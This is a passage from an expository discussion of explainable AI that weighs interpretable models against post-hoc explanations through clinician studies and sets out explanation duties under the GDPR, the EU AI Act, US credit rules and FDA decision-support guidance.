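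A doctor has good reason to take a system's next prediction seriously if the system has been right for 95% of several thousand similar patients. An explanation alone gives no such reason, because a faithful explanation of a bad model only describes bad reasoning accurately. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) quotes recent work that calls rigorous validation a more direct way to achieve the goals people associate with explanations.

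The usual reply is that a test covers only cases like those in the test data. If a model is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the test patients, its overall accuracy drops by at most one percentage point, and few people would notice. Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Such a network can be accurate until a hospital buys new equipment. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed estimates from a proprietary model that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders can't find out what went wrong because the model is secret.

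Rudin adds that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the X-ray problem. This claim seems at odds with her own doubts about post-hoc explanations, and later experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that it is too optimistic. When they added tags to X-rays, people who did not already suspect the tags often failed to find them with post-hoc methods.

The asthma pattern is harder to catch with a test, because data from more patients at the same hospital would confirm it as long as those with asthma still received intensive care. A trial in which the model decided who received intensive care would reveal the mistake, but patients would die as a result. A doctor who can read the model's asthma term can object before the trial begins.

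This works only if the expert recognises the fault, so a hospital that can read its model still needs to test it, especially on groups that are rare in the original data.

### The defence of approximate explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box, but claim that they still have three benefits.

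The first is that explanations can help people predict the model's output. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how changes in the input would affect the output. They argue that a doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give it. But this benefit must depend on the method and the model, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were hardly better than guessing at predicting the effects of small changes.

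The second benefit is that doctors and AI systems can be more accurate together when the doctors receive explanations. The evidence comes from an experiment with radiologists, which the next part of this section examines.

The third is justification. An explanation can help a doctor defend a decision, especially if it comes with information about how developers built the system, what data they used, what they did to avoid bias and where the system is known to fail. But Hatherley and colleagues also point out that a reason other than the real one is a poor guide to later decisions. A manager says he is turning down a project because the organisation lacks money, but he is actually worried about his own role. Lack of money is a good reason to refuse, but he will still refuse if the money appears. Similarly, "low oxygen" may justify treating a patient urgently even if the network responded to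 something else, but it will not help the doctor predict the network's answer for the next patient.

Their most general argument is that critics apply a double standard. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased and make listeners overconfident, yet medicine relies on them. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to ban post-hoc explanations because they are imperfect, but not to Rudin, who compares them with interpretable models rather than with human explanations.

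The two positions are largely compatible. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a black box with an explanation can be better than the same black box without one. Rudin argues that an equally accurate interpretable model is better than either. A hospital could act on both claims by using an additive model for blood tests and a black box with heatmaps for X-rays.

Researchers still disagree about whether a misleading explanation does more harm than none. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in some studies, explanations made people more likely to follow a machine uncritically, or made their decisions worse. They suggest that software could make doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output. Experiments with people can show how serious these harms are.

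### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged how likely three possible causes were, including pneumonia and heart failure.

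Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see explanations of the predictions as well.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% |
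| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered only about two of those points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could therefore see signs of the model's bias, but mostly did not use them to correct the model.

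The recovery could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. At the upper end, explanations would have reversed more than half of the damage. The trial is good evidence that clinicians can't rely on such explanations to protect them, but it isn't good evidence that the explanations had no effect.

### Radiologists and factory workers with heatmaps

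Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reported a more favourable result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Every radiologist saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the score.

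The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of X-rays with lesions that the radiologists detected and the share of healthy X-rays that they cleared. We can therefore calculate the second figure from the other two:

| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
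| X-rays with lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Healthy X-rays cleared | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The whole improvement came from radiologists raising about four fewer false alarms among the 43 healthy X-rays. The heatmaps did not help them find more lesions. The reduction in false alarms still matters, because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan.

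The last two rows suggest how it happened. Radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays, more agreement meant more correct answers. With so few errors, the difference in the last row may be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

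Hatherley and colleagues quote a claim from the study's summary that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. The claim was true only in the study's other experiment, in which 48 Siemens factory workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards. Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% and the share of defects found from 82% to 93%. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for those without.

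Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only visual inspection and one form of explanation. Defects and lesions appeared in 14% of the images, a higher rate than in ordinary work. Neither experiment had a group without AI, so the results show the effect of adding heatmaps to a score, but not whether the score itself helped.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

Reviews don't settle the matter. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

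Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). They call this research "methodologically fragile" and rate every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, even if its methods are otherwise good.

Some recent experiments found no benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered after seeing an AI's prediction, then again after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both times. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed data from expert dermatologists and found that explained advice was no better than unexplained advice. Combining independent judgements from people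 and the AI raised accuracy by three percentage points.

### Why the results differ

People can benefit from an explanation if they can check it quickly. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless circuit board to compare with the product, and the heatmap marked where something seemed wrong. If the component there looked normal, they could dismiss the warning. A radiologist looking at the marked region of an X-ray still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had an even harder task, because a highlighted region of the lungs doesn't show whether the model associated it with pneumonia or heart failure.

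It also matters whether the explanation gives people new information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments with text. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, probably because most readers can recognise a positive review without having the word "wonderful" highlighted. Detecting deception is much harder. In one dataset of hotel reviews that *Beyond AI advice* analysed, people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

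The AI's mistakes also differed between the trials. Senoner and colleagues' system made occasional errors, whereas half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' trial came from a systematically biased model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that biased explanations in an earlier study, apparently Jabbour and colleagues' trial, made participants less willing to trust the good ones. That could explain why explanations of the ordinary model added only 1.5 percentage points in that trial. If so, the benefit of explanations in a real hospital would depend on how many bad ones doctors had already seen.

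Finally, an explanation written to persuade can discourage people from using their own knowledge. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that 30% of participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations written by a language model, but lower when the study varied how persuasive the explanations were.

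### Do built-in explanations help people more?

Rudin's recommendation would be stronger if people made better decisions with built-in explanations than with post-hoc ones, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) set out to compare transparent models with explained black boxes, and it stresses that what users report about an explanation can differ from how they perform. None of the trials with clinicians described above directly compares the two kinds of explanation.

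Nicolson and colleagues tested built-in explanations with clinicians but didn't compare them with post-hoc explanations. Nine sonographers and one trainee doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a network's prediction, and then with both the prediction and its explanation. The network compared parts of each image with stored prototypes.

| Stage | Average error | Standard deviation |
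|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days | 4.3 days |
| With the prediction | 15.7 days | 6.6 days |
| With the prediction and explanation | 14.3 days | 4.2 days |

The prediction clearly helped, but the further improvement with explanations could easily be due to chance. All participants also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for part of it. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its answer.

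Some participants became less accurate when they saw the explanations, and some found them confusing. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to have improved, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants' average confidence rose slightly with explanations, but their trust in the network did not.

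*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports a much larger series of experiments, with 3,800 participants. Everyone used models that made identical predictions, but the models varied in how many inputs they had and whether participants could see how they worked. Participants who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, as Rudin would expect. But people with a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

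This is a problem for using interpretable models to catch bad predictions case by case. A developer or auditor with days to study a formula can find a suspicious asthma term, but a doctor who sees the whole formula with every patient's prediction may overlook an absurd one. However, the experiments compared transparent models with unexplained black boxes, so post-hoc explanations might have distracted people just as much.

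Ud Din and colleagues report some indirect evidence for explanations that use concepts or examples. Several studies linked them to improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures, while the effect of attribution methods such as heatmaps on decisions was less clear. These were mostly separate studies with different tasks and clinicians. Explanations that use concepts or examples also aren't always built into the network, since researchers can look for concepts or similar cases post hoc, after training it.

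A readable model like the hospital formula would allow a direct trial. One group of doctors would see the formula's own terms for each patient, and another would see Shapley values calculated for the same formula. Both groups would receive identical predictions, so any difference in their decisions would come from the explanations. The trial would need to include enough patients for whom the formula is wrong, such as those with asthma, to show which group notices the errors.

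## What the law requires to be explained

Some laws oblige organisations to explain certain decisions, whether or not explaining a decision improves it. None of the laws below requires a self-explanatory network. They differ in which decisions they cover, who receives the explanation and what it must contain, so a network may be suitable under one law but not another.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

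The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has special rules for decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

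A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator based its refusal on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to this information, her credit standing was very good.

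An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received a sufficient explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough. CK challenged this in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought the company should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

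The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how they led to the result, so that she can contest it. The company must explain the system even if it is complex.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This applies to self-explanatory networks too. A bank that published every weight of an additive network would give a perfectly faithful explanation, but most customers could not use it unless somebody translated the relevant curves into ordinary language.

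The Court suggested that it might be enough for a company to state how far different data would have changed the result, but left the Austrian judges to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case. For example, a company might tell a customer that it would have approved her if she had owed €3,000 less. The company could find this out for any network by changing the input and running the network again.

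### Trade secrets and human involvement

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law supported this by generally denying people access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list.

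The customer may therefore never see the formula, but the company can't decide that just by declaring the formula secret. The authority or court can also compare the explanation with the real calculation, which the customer usually can't do.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, a law firm's commentary, describes an earlier judgment that limits one way to avoid the duty to explain. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it decides about a contract. The right probably doesn't cover the decisions of a doctor who treats a predicted risk as one consideration among several. It is less clear whether it covers decisions at a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the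 prediction.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which people take part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

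Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The annex also includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so a model for deciding which pneumonia patients need intensive care could fall under Article 86. Article 86 does not cover the many other medical systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. It also excludes systems for critical infrastructure and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

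A network can supply only part of the explanation the law requires. Its attributions may help identify the main elements of a decision, but they can't show what role the system played in it. For example, only the bank can report that its employee approved the system's recommendation after ten seconds.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date the AI Act originally set for most of its provisions. In July 2026, the European Union's amending regulation (2026/1744) postponed most of the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. In the adopted text, the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities being set up slowly. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments did not change its date.

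However, the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 until then. A customer could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The amending regulation does not resolve this.

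Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could indefinitely exempt an unchanged credit model from the right to an explanation in Article 86. Organisations that supply or use systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if those systems don't change.

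### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to the reasons. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

The official commentary on Regulation B explains how to find the reasons when the lender uses a scoring system. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

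In the following invented example, the pass mark is 100 points and the applicant has 90:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall from those who just passed | Shortfall from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 20 | 32 | 28 | 12 | 8 |
| Payment history | 30 | 36 | 45 | 6 | 15 |
| Where the applicant shops | 10 | 13 | 24 | 3 | 14 |
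| Time in current job | 30 | 20 | 24 | −10 | −6 |
| Total | 90 | 101 | 121 | 11 | 31 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects debts and payment history, and the second selects payment history and where the applicant shops. The commentary allows both methods, and neither misrepresents the model.

Because this model only adds up points, each shortfall is also a Shapley value with its sign reversed, if the comparison group is the baseline. Lenders can therefore extend this approach to a neural network by calculating its Shapley values. But the result depends on the baseline, and other attribution methods may rank the factors differently.

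The commentary also allows any method with results "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. This standard is hard to apply to a network that does not assign separate points to each factor, because neither of the two methods can produce a result for comparison. An additive network avoids this difficulty. If it is also monotonic, the lender can guarantee that reducing debts will never lower the applicant's score.

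The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Lenders also do not have to say what change would have led to approval. An applicant with 90 points who learns only that debts were a principal reason does not know whether paying off €500 or €5,000 would be enough.

### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) takes the view that lenders can't use an algorithm that is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. It also notes that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate.

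Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the official sample form if it did not describe the actual reason. For example, a lender that reduced someone's credit because of what they bought would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025 along with many other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one.

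The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific principal reasons, however complex their models are. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the agency regards guidance as generally non-binding. An article by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A judge may find the reasoning in the circulars persuasive, but lenders no longer have the agency's official position on when a post-hoc explanation is accurate enough.

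### Independent review by clinicians

US medical law treats an explanation as one of the conditions for an exemption. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
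2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to health care professionals.
4. It enables these professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how developers can meet the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that they describe in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how they developed it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should provide relevant information and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians with information.

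The guidance does not require developers to reveal a model's weights or calculate attributions. The FDA thinks clinicians would benefit from seeing clearly how the software applied its logic to the patient, but most of its recommendations concern the evidence behind the software. This emphasis is close to London's view that tested reliability can matter more than an explanation.

The hospital formula would meet much of the fourth condition, because a doctor could check each contribution to the patient's risk. But software that used it to decide who needs intensive care immediately would probably be a medical device. The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the condition, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It is also concerned that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially in urgent situations.

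The FDA draws a similar line for software that predicts heart problems. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, if it meets the other conditions. If the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device.

A network that analyses X-rays fails the first condition because its input is a medical image, so it does not qualify even if it has a perfect concept bottleneck with readable concepts. Hospitals can still use such a network, but its developers have to comply with the rules for medical devices.

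### When the explainer and the recipient are opponents

A doctor and a software developer usually both want the patient to recover. A lender and a rejected applicant have less in common. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for many legal purposes:

1. The applicant wants grounds to challenge the decision, while the lender wants to defend it.
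2. The lender chooses the model, the explanation method and the method's settings.
3. For a complex model, different methods and settings can produce different explanations, and no agreed standard determines which one is correct.
4. The lender can therefore choose an explanation that serves its own interests.
5. The applicant can't see the model, so they can't tell whether the lender has done this.

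In the credit table, a lender could hide that it judges people by where they shop without misstating any number. If it compares the applicant with those who narrowly passed, shopping is no longer one of the two principal reasons.

The example also shows that a readable model does not completely solve the problem. The table describes a simple sum, but the lender still has a choice when it reduces four factors to two reasons. With a readable model, though, a regulator who sees the points can immediately repeat the comparison with the other group.

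The most promising answer to Bordt and colleagues is that the law can take this choice away from the lender. It could prescribe the method and the baseline in advance and give a regulator access to the model. It could also require claims that the regulator can test, such as "We would have approved you if you had owed €3,000 less", which is true or false whatever method the lender used to find it. The CK judgment already provides part of this answer by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to disclose the protected information to an authority or a court.

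This answer works only if somebody checks. Lenders could also choose among several true statements. If the applicant could have qualified either by owing €3,000 less or by shopping elsewhere, a lender that mentions only the debts tells the truth but hides the factor the applicant would most want to contest. To prevent this, the law would have to specify which changes lenders must report, such as the smallest sufficient change in each factor.

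A regulator with access to a lender's model can check for discrimination across thousands of applicants by testing the model directly, without any explanation from the lender. But a single applicant still needs to know what to contest, and a tested explanation can provide that.

### Which duties a post-hoc explanation could meet

None of the rules described here excludes an explanation just because it is post-hoc. The table below shows what post-hoc explanations could contribute and what regulators or courts have yet to clarify.

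| Duty | What a post-hoc method could supply | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A tested change in the data that would have altered the result | Whether an approximation such as LIME describes the principles "actually applied" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The inputs that most affected the system's output | What counts as a main element, and whether people can use the right before December 2027 |
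| US credit law | A ranking of the factors that lowered the score | Which methods and baselines are acceptable for a network without separate points |
| FDA's fourth condition | Reasons for an individual recommendation, alongside evidence from clinical studies | Whether attributions help to show the basis of a recommendation, or whether clinicians need to see the logic itself |

The GDPR duty is the easiest to match with a particular kind of post-hoc explanation, because the Court suggested describing how different data would have changed the result. Post-hoc methods could also meet the US credit duty if the lender can show that the factors it names lowered the score. The lender could test this by replacing each factor with its value for a successful applicant and running the network again, although factors that interact can still produce more than one ranking of the factors.

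A post-hoc explanation can meet only part of Article 86's requirement, because the organisation must also describe how its staff used the system's output. It is unclear whether the FDA's condition requires such an explanation, or whether one would be enough to meet it. None of the FDA's three detailed examples for that condition mentions attributions. They rely on practice guidelines, clinical studies or comparisons with similar patients, which a clinician can examine without knowing how a neural network works.

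A justification written by a language model would be risky under any of these rules, because it may leave out what affected the answer. If a bank's language model refuses a loan and its justification cites the applicant's debts, the bank would have to rerun the model with different debts to check whether the refusal depended on them before it could present them as the reason.
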